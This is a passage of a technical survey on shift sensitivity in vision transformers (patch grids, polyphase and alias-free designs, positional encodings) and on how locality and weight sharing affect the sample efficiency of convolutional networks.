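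### Positional encodings, windows and merged patches

In the example, a shift of four pixels only swapped the tokens. With an absolute positional encoding, which adds a fixed vector to the token at each place in the grid, the shift also changes the tokens' values. If the vectors for the two places are 1 and 2, the original tokens become −3 and 2, while those of the shifted row become 1 and −2. The attention layers therefore receive different numbers even though the patches are the same.

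A relative encoding instead adds a learned number to each attention score that depends only on the offset between two tokens. Moving both tokens by the same amount preserves their offset unless only one of them wraps around the edge. In a row of four tokens, the neighbours at positions 2 and 3 have an offset of −1. After a circular shift of one, they are at positions 3 and 0, with an offset of 3. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) solves this by replacing each offset with its remainder after division by the number of tokens, so both offsets become 3.

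Many later transformers add more grids. Comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation, so designs such as Swin divide the tokens into fixed windows and apply attention only within each window. They also merge neighbouring tokens between stages, which is another strided convolution. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues made all of these steps equivariant in a small Swin trained on CIFAR-10, then restored the ordinary version of one step at a time. Consistency under circular shifts fell from 100% to 96.3% with the ordinary patch embedding, 95.6% with the ordinary windows and 94.6% with the ordinary merging. The unmodified Swin scored 83.3%. The initial patch grid is therefore only one of several comparable causes of shift sensitivity in this type of transformer.

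### How much augmentation can teach

Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, asked whether data augmentation could give transformers the shift tolerance that CNNs get from their architecture. She placed each 32 × 32 CIFAR image in the centre of a 48 × 48 frame of average colour, then enlarged the frame to 224 × 224 for training. At test time, she moved the image to each of the 289 positions in the frame. These shifts avoided two problems in earlier tests, cutting off part of the picture and changing its size.

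The table gives accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 images for a CNN (ResNet-18), a vision transformer (CaiT) and a network that uses fully connected layers to mix patches (ResMLP). Besides the flips and crops, the advanced recipe uses colour and shape changes, erased regions and blends of two images.

| Training | ResNet-18 | CaiT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 90.85% | 77.58% | 79.99% |
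| Flips and crops of up to 4 pixels | 96.10% | 87.69% | 87.73% |
| Advanced recipe without shifts | 96.35% | 95.09% | 91.90% |
| Full advanced recipe | 97.74% | 97.25% | 96.03% |

Without augmentation, CNNs lost up to about 10% of their accuracy when the image was moved, while the other two designs lost as much as 30% to 50%. Training with crops of at most one pixel was enough to make the CNNs almost perfectly robust to shifts of eight pixels. The other designs needed the full advanced recipe, but with it they also tolerated shifts twice as large as those in their training images.

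The training recipe without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy by more than 17 points but made it little more robust to shifts. Training on varied images does not teach a transformer to ignore position unless the variation includes shifts in position.

Gunasekar suggested that very large datasets might provide robustness without help from the architecture. Shifman and Weiss later cited this suggestion and found DINOv2 and OpenCLIP still unstable. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Gunasekar measured average accuracy, which misses changes in individual predictions that cancel out, and one pixel of movement in her frame became almost five pixels at the network's input. She also used only small images and one transformer design, so her results are weak evidence about one-pixel shifts of full-size photographs.

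### Letting the image choose the patch grid

The polyphase rule described earlier, which chooses a sampling grid from the image's content, also works for patches. Ding and colleagues apply it by shifting the image instead of the grid. Their method divides the pixels into p² sets, one for each offset within a p × p patch, finds the set with the largest norm and shifts the image circularly until that set lies at the top-left corners of the patches.

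In the example, the set containing the 3 has the largest norm. The original row moves one place to the left and the row shifted by one moves two places, so both become 3 1 2 0 0 0 0 0 and produce the same patches. The row shifted by four becomes 0 0 0 0 3 1 2 0, which contains the same patches in the opposite order. Ding and colleagues use the same procedure before window attention. They replace the positional encoding with a circularly padded convolution, which lets nearby tokens influence each other without encoding their absolute position.

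On ImageNet, a small ViT kept its predicted label under 86.6% of random shifts of up to 15 pixels, compared with 85.6% for ViT-Base and 91.3% for Twins, a transformer with windowed attention. The modified versions all reached 100%. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose, by 0.85 points for the small ViT, 0.77 for ViT-Base and 0.02 for Twins. The first two gains are weak evidence that the modifications improve accuracy, because the much larger ViT-Base was less accurate than the small ViT, which suggests that the training recipe did not suit ViT-Base.

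The abstract reports that shifts of a few pixels cut Twins' accuracy from 80.57% to 62.40%. Accuracy under random shifts was 79.90%, so the larger drop probably comes from the paper's other test, which uses the worst of 30 shifts for each image. As with CNNs, only a few shifts do much harm.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues choose the patch grid after the embedding. They compute the tokens for every grid offset and keep the set with the highest score. The score does not depend on the tokens' order. They tested four transformers on ImageNet with circular shifts and crop shifts. The table compares each ordinary network with its adaptive version.

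| Network | Consistency, circular shifts | Consistency, crop shifts | Accuracy with crop-shift training setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.68% / 99.98% | 92.41% / 93.24% | 81.18% / 81.60% |
| SwinV2-T | 87.68% / 99.98% | 93.24% / 94.04% | 81.76% / 82.10% |
| CvT-13 | 86.87% / 100% | 92.80% / 93.41% | 81.59% / 81.48% |
| MViTv2-T | 90.03% / 100% | 93.88% / 94.08% | 82.21% / 82.40% |

The guarantee removes nearly all failures under circular shifts, but only 3% to 12% of those under crop shifts. A single new column of pixels at the edge can change which grid is selected, and then every patch changes. The benefit was larger on CIFAR-10, where the adaptive Swin raised consistency under ordinary shifts from 86.35% to 96.00% and accuracy by more than three points.

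The adaptive networks processed 10% to 20% fewer images per second. Most of the added time in Swin came from the patch embedding, which took 36 milliseconds instead of 8 because it works on the full-size image.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also tested segmentation on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes. Under circular shifts, the adaptive Swin kept the labels of all pixels, while the standard Swin kept 87.3%. Under ordinary shifts, the adaptive Swin kept 93.5% and the standard Swin 93.4%, so the improvement again almost disappeared.

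### An attention layer that tolerates fractional shifts

A half-pixel shift creates values that are not in any of the polyphase grids. *Alias-Free ViT* handles this case by adapting the alias-free convnet's approach to a transformer.

The patch embedding needs a low-pass filter before its stride. A single filter for a stride of 16 would remove all detail with a wavelength shorter than 32 pixels, so the design uses a short CNN with several smaller strides and a filter before each. It also upsamples before each nonlinear function and downsamples after it, for the reason given in the section on filtering.

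Attention needs a different change. Ordinary attention applies the softmax to scores for individual pairs of positions, and a half-pixel shift changes those scores in a way that the softmax does not preserve. The alias-free transformer builds on XCiT, whose attention compares channels instead of positions. In general form, its output is

Q f(KᵀV),

where f can be any function of a matrix. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies one channel of K by one channel of V at every position and adds up the products, so its size depends on the number of channels and not on the number of tokens.

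The proof that KᵀV ignores shifts uses the Fourier transform. The sum of the products of two signals equals, up to a constant, the sum over frequencies ω of

K̂(ω) V̂*(ω),

where the hats mark Fourier transforms and the star marks the complex conjugate. Shifting both signals by τ, which may be a fraction of a pixel, multiplies K̂(ω) by e^(iωτ) and V̂*(ω) by e^(−iωτ). The two factors cancel, so every entry of KᵀV stays the same.

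The three-position wave from the section on filtering illustrates this. Its values are 1, −0.5, −0.5, and a half-position shift changes them to 0.5, 0.5, −1. Squaring each value gave results that were not shifted copies of each other, but the squares add up to 1.5 in both cases.

Since KᵀV does not change, neither does f(KᵀV), even if f includes a softmax. Each channel of the output is then a fixed mixture of the channels of Q, which all move with the image, so the output does too. The network adds its class token only in the last two blocks, where the token contributes a constant to KᵀV. The network has no positional encoding. Removing the encoding from an ordinary XCiT-Nano raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 70.7%, probably because the convolutions inside its blocks already distinguish neighbouring patches from distant ones.

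The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet under circular shifts. The worst-case columns give the share of images that each network classified correctly under all 169 shifts in a grid. The grid covers shifts of up to 6 pixels in whole-pixel steps or up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training hours |
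|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 |
| Polyphase | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 |

The alias-free version lost 0.2 points of accuracy but gained more than 10 points in the worst case. For whole-pixel shifts, the polyphase version matched it in the worst case with a fifth of the training time, so the extra computation helps only with fractional shifts. The half-pixel test overstates the polyphase network's robustness to fractional shifts, because any two of the test's half-pixel shifts in the same direction differ by a whole number of pixels and so give the same output.

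The alias-free version also had the highest worst-case accuracy under crop shifts and bilinear fractional shifts, ahead of Swin, CvT and a much larger ordinary ViT. That ViT lost the most accuracy under crop shifts but did better than the unmodified Swin, CvT and XCiT under bilinear fractional shifts. The ranking of the unmodified models therefore depends on the type of shift.

Built-in invariance did not help when there was little training data. The alias-free XCiT-Small was less accurate than the ordinary one when both were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, by 0.7, 1.9 and 1.1 points respectively. It was slightly more accurate on all three when both started from ImageNet weights. Both versions used the same ImageNet training recipe, which may suit the ordinary network better.

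### Averaging over patch grids

The polyphase and alias-free designs have all been tested on image classification. The next two remedies have been tested only on dense prediction, where the network gives an output for every pixel or patch, so their effect on ImageNet labels is unknown. Both work with existing DINO models, without training a new one from scratch.

The first is four-grid averaging, which Ercan applied to DINOv2 and DINOv3. The method pads the image with mirrored pixels so that the grids start at offsets of (0, 0), (0, p/2), (p/2, 0) and (p/2, p/2). It needs no training, but averaging over four of 256 possible grids does not give an exact guarantee.

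On ADE20K, this raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.77% to 45.16% for DINOv2 and from 48.82% to 49.58% for DINOv3. On indoor scenes, it lowered DINOv3's depth error from 0.651 to 0.628.

Some of this improvement could come from averaging several predictions of any kind. Ercan checked this on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, by using the same number of runs for other ways of shifting the image.

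| Method | Runs | Overlap | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grid | 1 | 52.90% | 21 |
| Random shifts smaller than a patch | 4 | 53.00% | 84 |
| Whole-pixel shifts | 4 | 53.22% | 83 |
| Four evenly spaced grids | 4 | 53.53% | 88 |
| Sixteen grids | 16 | 53.58% | 347 |

Whole-pixel shifts also gave half of the 0.63-point gain. The advantage of spacing the grids evenly is 0.31 points on one dataset, which is small for a method that quadruples the running time. The gains were larger near the edges of objects. In a test on models trained with synthetic street scenes, DINOv2's overlap within five pixels of a boundary rose from 24.45% to 26.42%. A pixel near a boundary is more likely to share its patch with another object, and moving the grid changes which object that is.

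The averaging has to happen after the transformer. When Ercan averaged the patch embeddings and ran the transformer once, the overlap for DINOv3 in the same kind of test fell from 51.94% to 44.48%. The four embeddings describe different sets of pixels, so their average is unlike any patch the transformer was trained on.

### Reducing positional bias in DINOv2

*What DINO saw* studies the positional encoding instead of the grid. It first measured how much position information DINO features contain, using 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. For each image, it trained a linear model on about 2.5% of the patches to predict a patch's coordinates from its features, then tested the model on the rest. The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position.

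The small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored 0.86 and 0.97, compared with 0.07 for a ViT trained on ImageNet labels and 0.12 for CLIP, which learned from captions. DINOv3's score is surprising because the model uses RoPE, a relative encoding that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In a test with a fixed random input, a single attention layer with RoPE could still learn to output each token's coordinates, so a relative encoding is not enough to prevent positional bias.

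The remedy replaces DINOv2's encoding with ALiBi, which subtracts the distance between two tokens from their attention score:

softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ/√d − dist(i, j)).

Distances wrap around the edges of the image, so every token has the same set of distances to the others. The modified network then trains to reproduce the original DINOv2's features, except that training sets the four channels with the most position information to zero. The R² score fell to −0.06. A control that kept those channels at zero but used a fixed absolute encoding learned the bias again.

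The table extends the earlier DINOv2 segmentation test on rolled and upside-down images to the ALiBi network and a network with no positional encoding.

| Network | Unaltered | Wrap-around shift | Upside down | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| No encoding | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |

ALiBi removed the loss from wrap-around shifts, but that loss was already tiny. Neither new network is guaranteed to be robust to shifts smaller than a patch, because both still cut the image on a fixed grid. Turning the image upside down still lowered ALiBi's score by 0.27, and the network without any encoding lost about as much. Most of that loss must therefore come from other sources, such as asymmetric patch filters and training photographs that are nearly always upright.

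ALiBi features had a much larger advantage over DINOv2's when there were few labels. On microscope images of nickel alloys, with a classifier trained on a few scribbled labels in five images, overlap after the first round of labelling was 0.57 with ALiBi features and 0.29 with DINOv2's. With more labels, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.69. This narrowing would be expected if a classifier needs enough data to learn to ignore position.

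ALiBi also has drawbacks. For a 1,500 × 1,500 image, storing the distances raised memory use from 240 to 765 megabytes. When a picture was enlarged from 518 to 1,246 pixels, the features began to follow local colour and texture, and patches from a single large object no longer had similar features.

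## What locality and weight sharing contribute to learning

Convolution affects how many training examples a network needs and how stable its predictions are. Both effects come from two constraints, locality (each unit reads a small window) and weight sharing (all positions use the same filter). To separate their contributions, researchers compare CNNs with locally connected networks, which read the same windows but have a separate filter for each position, and with fully connected networks, in which every unit reads the whole input with its own weights.

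### Counting parameters

For example, a layer might take a 32 × 32 colour image and produce 16 feature maps of the same height and width. A 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights, nine for each colour, plus one constant term.

| Layer | Each unit reads | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 3 × 3 window, shared filter | 28 × 16 | 448 |
| Locally connected | 3 × 3 window, own filter | 28 × 16 × 1,024 positions | 458,752 |
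| Fully connected | Whole image, own weights | 3,073 × 16,384 units | 50,348,032 |

Weight sharing divides the number of parameters by 1,024, the number of positions, and locality divides it by about 110. These factors don't show which matters more for learning, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how many examples a network needs. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any CNN if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the advantage of convolution must therefore also depend on the training algorithm. Gradient descent could find these weights, but nothing in the algorithm favors them.

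### Why fully connected networks need more examples

Li and colleagues base their argument on a symmetry of training. Suppose we replace every pixel with a fixed mixture of all the pixels, chosen so that distances between images stay the same. This is a rotation of the space of images, although the result looks like noise to a person. A fully connected first layer can undo the rotation by rotating its own weights, and random Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation. Each step of gradient descent preserves this symmetry, so the network learns the scrambled images exactly as well as the originals. Nothing built into the network favors the original task over its scrambled versions, so it needs examples to distinguish them.

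A small example shows how rotation symmetry can slow learning. Each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. An algorithm with the rotation symmetry can use only the inner products between the test image and the training images, which are the sums of the products of matching pixels. If no training image has its nonzero pixel in the same place as the test image, all of these inner products are zero and the prediction cannot depend on the label. With fewer than d/2 training images, this happens at least half of the time, so the algorithm is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A convolution with a single weight, followed by a sum over positions, can learn the task from one example.

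In the main theorem, each input consists of 2d independent Gaussian values, and the label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d values is greater than that of the last d. Any algorithm with the rotation symmetry needs at least on the order of d² examples, while the number a two-layer CNN needs does not depend on d. The d² comes from the number of independent ways to rotate a d-dimensional space, d(d − 1)/2, which is 499,500 for d = 1,000.

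The lower bound holds for fully connected networks of any depth and width trained by gradient descent, including with momentum and weight decay. It does not cover Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight, because Adam's training is symmetric only under reordering of the pixels. For such methods, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap. To distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two white pixels with a gap between them at 25% error, a fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples, while a CNN needs a number that does not grow with d.

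They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with an artificial label for whether the first colour channel had a larger norm than the second. The CNNs consistently did better than the fully connected networks. Because the CNNs had both locality and weight sharing, neither the theorem nor the experiment shows how much each contributed.

### Tasks that separate the two constraints

Weight sharing does not help on every task. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) studies labels that depend on a few consecutive bits at one fixed place in the input. Locally connected networks are "as good as" CNNs on this task, since the pattern never moves and sharing weights across positions has no benefit.

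*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) studies a task that repeats the same local calculation across the input. The input is 4d independent Gaussian values, grouped into neighbouring pairs. The target takes the difference of the squares in each pair, adds up the differences within each half of the input, and multiplies the two sums. Up to constants and small factors, a CNN needs log² d examples to learn this target, a locally connected network needs d, and a fully connected network needs d².

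The reason is again symmetry. A locally connected network has separate weights for each pair, and its initial weights treat the two members of a pair alike, so swapping the values in any selection of pairs does not change how well it learns. With 2d pairs there are 2²ᵈ possible selections, and ruling out the wrong ones takes a number of examples proportional to d. A CNN applies one filter to all the pairs, so it processes them all the same way. The fully connected network has the much larger rotation symmetry, so it needs on the order of d² examples.

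The upper bounds assume a training procedure that finds the best-fitting network under a penalty on large weights. The lower bounds apply to stochastic gradient descent and, for locally connected networks, also to Adam. The theorem therefore does not show that gradient descent would train the CNN with only log² d examples.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that neither task looks much like vision, where a local object can appear anywhere in an uninformative background. In both tasks, the difficulty comes from how the two halves of the input interact. Their own task divides an image into k patches of d values each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and Gaussian noise covers the whole image. The label is the sign of the pattern. Each network has k hidden units, which set weak responses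 to zero, so they can discard patches that contain only noise.

The table gives the number of examples each network needs, ignoring constants and logarithms. All the formulas also grow in proportion to the noise variance. The last column sets that variance to 1 and uses 100 patches of 100 values.

| Network | Examples needed | For k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | At least k²d | 1,000,000 |
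| Locally connected | Between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | At most k + d | 200 |

The factor d comes from learning a pattern with d values. A fully connected network needs k times as many samples to locate the patches, and k times as many again to learn the pattern separately in each. Locality removes the first factor of k. In a locally connected network, though, the pattern still appears in each filter's window in only one image out of k, whereas a shared filter can learn from every image. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra k in the CNN's k + d comes from their method of proof. Their upper bounds, unlike those of Wang and Wu, hold for a version of gradient descent.

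The pattern always fills exactly one patch, so it moves only by whole patches. The task therefore includes none of the one-pixel shifts that change the predictions of real classifiers.

### The slope of the learning curve

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, asked how fast the error falls as the training set grows. Learning curves often follow a power law,

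error ∝ n^(−β),

where n is the number of examples. For a general function of d variables, β is about 1/d, so learning from large inputs becomes hopelessly slow. This is the curse of dimensionality.

In their model, the function to learn is a sum of random functions, each of which depends on a window of t neighbouring values. The learner is kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples and describes very wide networks whose features barely change during training. If the learner's window covers s ≥ t values, the exponent β is α/s, where α measures the smoothness of the target. This exponent does not depend on the size of the input or on weight sharing.

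With α = 1 and a window of three values, β is 1/3, so halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as many examples. If the window covers an entire input of nine values, β is 1/9 and halving the error takes 2⁹ = 512 times as many. Weight sharing does not change these ratios, but it reduces the number of examples needed at every level of error by a factor equal to the number of patches, because a local learner without it has to learn the same function again in each patch. A window that is too small is worse than one that is too large, because if s is less than t, the learner cannot represent the target and more data does not reduce the error.

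Numerical experiments agreed with these predictions, and on CIFAR-10 the error also fell faster with smaller windows. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality, not weight sharing, is the main reason CNNs perform well. This is right about the slope of the learning curve, but a constant factor can matter just as much for training sets of realistic size. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 positions, so the factor from weight sharing could be as large as 1,024, and few people can collect that much more data.

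Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, calculate separately how much locality and average pooling reduce the number of training examples needed. Pooling adds approximate shift invariance, but both it and locality narrow the range of functions the learner can represent. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) examines a different benefit, that gradient descent tends to settle on simpler solutions because its steps are unstable around others. The only architectural requirement for this effect is small windows, so it occurs with or without shared weights.

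### An exact comparison

Most of these results are bounds or rates, which can involve large constants. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) instead calculate the whole course of training in a simplified model. A fixed teacher network labels random inputs, and a student network learns to reproduce the labels.

Each input has P positions in a ring, with D features at each position. The teacher slides a filter covering kₜ positions around the ring, passes each response λₚ through an S-shaped function g, and adds up the results:

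f(x) = Σₚ g(λₚ).

The features are Gaussian, and the label may include noise. One student is a CNN with the same structure as the teacher, and the other is a locally connected network with a separate filter at each of the P positions. Both use windows of kₛ positions, where kₛ is at least kₜ. They are trained by stochastic gradient descent, using each example once, so the number of training steps equals the number of examples.

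When D is very large, the random details average out. The error then depends only on how closely the student's filters match the teacher's and one another. Mori and Weber derive equations for how these quantities change during training. Simulations with D = 1,000 already match the equations closely.

If the positions are statistically independent, the two students follow the same error curve, except that the locally connected student takes exactly P times as many examples. The update rule explains why. After each example, the shared filter changes in proportion to

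δ Σₚ g′(λₚ) xₚ,

where δ is the error on that example, xₚ is the part of the input that the filter reads at position p, and g′ is the slope of g. A separate filter receives only the term for its own position. With independent positions, the P terms make the shared filter's average progress P times as large, and they also make the squared size of its random movements P times as large. One step of the CNN is therefore equivalent to P steps of the other student, even when the learning rate is high enough for noise to matter.

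Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, find a similar reduction in the number of examples needed in a related model, and show that data augmentation can provide it too. Their teacher sums the responses to r shifted copies of one pattern. The pattern and the input each have d values. For the main class of functions they study, a network with shared weights starts to recover the pattern after about d^(p−1) examples, where p is at least 3 and depends on the function. A network with separate weights needs r times as many. But if it averages its loss over all r shifted versions of each example, it needs no more than the network with shared weights.

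Averaging leaves the expected update unchanged but reduces its noise, which allows a learning rate r times as high. This reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation, because each step processes r inputs. The result applies only to the start of learning, when one of the network's weight vectors first develops a definite correlation with one of the teacher's.

### Filters that are wider than necessary

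Mori and Weber use the CNN student to study locality. The number of examples the student needs grows in proportion to D if its window matches the teacher's, and to D log D if its window is larger. They obtained these rates numerically from their equations and did not prove them.

The extra factor comes from having several equally good solutions. A teacher's filter that covers one position fits into a three-position window in three places. All three give the same output, because moving a filter within its window only shifts the feature map, which doesn't change the sum over positions. Gradient descent has to converge to one of them, but a random starting point gives none of them a strong advantage.

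The equations are also symmetric under a mirror reflection of the filter. A student that starts out perfectly symmetric stays symmetric, so it can never choose between a solution and its mirror image, and its error stops falling. A random start is slightly asymmetric, by an amount of order 1/√D. The asymmetry grows like e^(κa), where a is the number of examples divided by D and κ is a positive constant. It reaches a substantial size when

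e^(κa)/√D ≈ 1, which gives a ≈ (ln D)/(2κ).

The student therefore stays on a plateau for a time proportional to log D, then its error drops abruptly. When the windows match, the only solution respects the symmetry, so this delay does not occur.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, raising D from a thousand to a million only doubles the length of the plateau relative to D. This penalty for a window a few positions too wide is much smaller than the extra factor of k that fully connected networks incur in the task of Lahoti and colleagues. Mori and Weber expect some other activation functions to require more than D examples even with matching windows, and leave open the role of locality in those cases.

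### Correlated positions

Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other, so positions in real images are not independent. Mori and Weber model this by giving each feature the same correlation, c, between every pair of positions. Even a moderate correlation changes the result. In a simulation with four positions and c = 0.5, the locally connected student learned faster than the CNN from the same number of examples.

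One reason is that the CNN starts from a larger error. Its filter is random at first, and when the inputs at different positions are similar, the filter makes similar mistakes at all of them, which add up. The separate filters of the locally connected student make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel. Four errors of size 1 with the same sign add up to 4, whose square is 16, whereas four errors with independent random signs have an average squared sum of 4. With four positions, c = 0.5 and a teacher whose weights have a typical size of 1, the formulas in the paper give a starting error of about 6.5 for the CNN and 4.6 for the locally connected student.

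The same effect matters at the end of training. If the labels are noisy and the learning rate η stays constant, the weights keep jittering around the right solution, and the error settles at a floor. For small η, the floor of the locally connected student is

ησ²P / (π√(1 + 2T)),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and T is the average squared size of the teacher's weights. The CNN's floor is higher by

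ησ²P(P − 1)c / (π√((1 + T)² − T²c²)).

The extra term is zero when c = 0. Otherwise it grows roughly with the square of the number of positions, because each pair of positions contributes. With six positions, c = 0.5 and T = 1, the CNN's floor is about 3.2 times as high.

These comparisons give both students the same learning rate, but in practice each student's rate would be tuned separately. Mori and Weber therefore also found the best constant learning rate for each student, for each length of training and each value of c. The locally connected student did better in short training runs, and the CNN did better in long ones. Whenever c was above zero, the CNN's best learning rate was lower than the locally connected student's. The CNN can use small steps because it approaches the teacher faster at low learning rates, and small steps compensate for its extra error because the floor is proportional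 to η.

The changeover comes later when the correlation is stronger, at a number of examples roughly proportional to c × D. In the paper's main case, with four positions and a filter covering one of them, the approximate formula gives a changeover at about two examples per feature for c = 0.5, or 2,000 examples if D is 1,000. The formula strictly applies only to very short training, but it agrees well with the boundary that Mori and Weber calculated numerically. Correlation can therefore reverse the advantage of weight sharing early in training, but only briefly in this model.

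### From Gaussian inputs to photographs

The model leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult to classify. Its inputs are Gaussian, with no objects or edges, and every pair of positions is equally correlated, whereas in natural images the correlation falls with distance. The students predict a number rather than a class, and they never see an example twice, so they cannot memorise a training set. Most importantly, the teacher is itself a CNN, so weight sharing is exactly the right assumption, whereas in photographs it is only approximately right, since the sky is usually at the top. Some of the findings do not depend on the activation function, however. With ReLU, the P-fold speed-up again appeared for independent positions and failed for correlated ones, and the CNN's error floor again rose with c.

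Experiments on photographs agree with the theory that both constraints help. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) compares the three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers. For both deep and shallow designs, the gap in accuracy between locally connected and fully connected networks was much larger than the gap between CNNs and locally connected networks, so locality contributed more than weight sharing on these datasets. Without weight sharing, the benefit of extra layers disappeared.

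*Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) examines how closely a locally connected network can approach a CNN. Without augmentation, the locally connected network did much worse than the CNN on small photographs. Training on images shifted by up to four pixels, with each image repeated up to 16 times, helped only a little compared with sharing weights. This is compatible with the result of Waber and colleagues, whose augmented network is trained on every possible shift of each example at every step. Shifts of up to four pixels allow only 81 positions, and 16 repetitions cover at most a fifth of them. Pulling the filters at different positions towards one another every ten batches worked about as well on CIFAR as the 16 repetitions. On ImageNet, a small ResNet-18 trained that way reached 59.3% accuracy, 4.2 points below the convolutional version.

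Real images also have structure at several scales that the single-layer models omit, since edges form parts and parts form objects. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) tests this on synthetic data with several levels of hidden variables, which the networks learned one level at a time. Locally connected networks learned the first two levels about as fast as CNNs, but took noticeably longer to learn the third and longer still to learn the fourth. Weight sharing may therefore help more with deep structure than the single-layer models suggest.

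### Faster learning without invariance

A network can learn faster because of weight sharing and still be sensitive to shifts. The CNNs in Mori and Weber and in Lahoti and colleagues are invariant because they add up the responses at all positions, which is also the last step in the proof for stride-1 networks. The CNN in the main theorem of Li and colleagues instead has a separate output weight for each half of the input. It needs separate weights because swapping the two halves reverses the label, so an invariant network could not learn the task.

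A more invariant network can be less accurate. In Mori and Weber's model, each filter of the locally connected student approaches the teacher's filter, so the student becomes nearly invariant without any built-in symmetry. Label noise keeps its filters slightly different from one another, so it never becomes exactly invariant. When positions are correlated and both networks use the same small learning rate, this student ends with lower error than the CNN, which is exactly invariant.

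Some of the statistical benefit of weight sharing may come simply from having fewer independent weights. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) derives bounds on the number of examples such networks need. The bounds for some kinds of weight sharing that do not produce equivariance are similar to those for equivariant networks. Locality helps too, but it limits what the network can express.

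Wang and Wu construct a CNN with strides that is far from shift-invariant. Each layer has one shared filter that reads two values and moves in steps of two. In a row of eight values, a first layer with weights (0, 1) keeps the second, fourth, sixth and eighth. A second layer with weights (0, 1) keeps the fourth and eighth, and a third with weights (1, 0) keeps only the fourth. The network's six weights are all local and shared, yet its output depends on only one position. If the input moves one place to the right, the output becomes the value that was third. Wang and Wu consider the ability to select positions a strength, because it lets a CNN learn functions of a few distant pixels from about log² d examples, where d is the input dimension.

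## When built-in symmetry beats learned symmetry

The theory in the previous section compares networks that start from random weights and learn from a fixed number of examples. In practice, developers can also collect more images, augment the ones they have, or start from a network pretrained on millions of photographs. Any of these might let a network learn the symmetry that convolution would otherwise build in.

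### Convolution as a starting point

One way to find out what convolution contributes is to train a network with it and then remove the constraint. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) trained a small CNN on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. At several points during training, they copied it into a fully connected network that computed the same function, with zero weights wherever the CNN had no connection. They then trained each copy for another 100 epochs with every weight free to change.

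The CNN reached about 72% accuracy, while a fully connected network of the same design reached at most 57.5% from an ordinary random start. Networks that began as CNNs and had their convolutional constraints removed before any training reached 62.5%, so even the layout of an untrained CNN is a better starting point. Networks that had the constraints removed after about 20 epochs ended up more accurate than the CNN.

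The released networks stayed close to convolution. The weights absent from the CNN never exceeded 8% of the total weight norm, compared with about 97% in the ordinary fully connected network. The added weights formed silhouettes of whole objects, which were useless alone but raised accuracy when combined with the local filters. d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that convolution helps mainly early in training, when it leads gradient descent to good solutions it would otherwise miss.

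Neyshabur came close to a CNN's accuracy without ever imposing convolution. His algorithm in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, called β-LASSO, adds two operations to ordinary training. At each step it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and then it deletes any weight whose size is below a threshold:

θ ← θ − η(∇L + λ sign θ), then θ ← 0 wherever |θ| < βλ.

Here η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, λ is the strength of the pull towards zero, and β sets the threshold.

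| Network | Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Ordinary | 78.63% |
| Fully connected | β-LASSO | 85.19% |
| Locally connected | Ordinary | 85.86% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 87.05% |

The surviving weights in the first layer clustered in small neighbourhoods, although the algorithm was not told which pixels are neighbours. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' lower bound, which covers only algorithms that learn equally well from any rotation of pixel space, because a penalty on individual weights breaks that symmetry. The network learned locality but not weight sharing, and it needed 4,000 epochs, about 256 million starting weights and an augmentation recipe designed for photographs.

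### The case for learning from data

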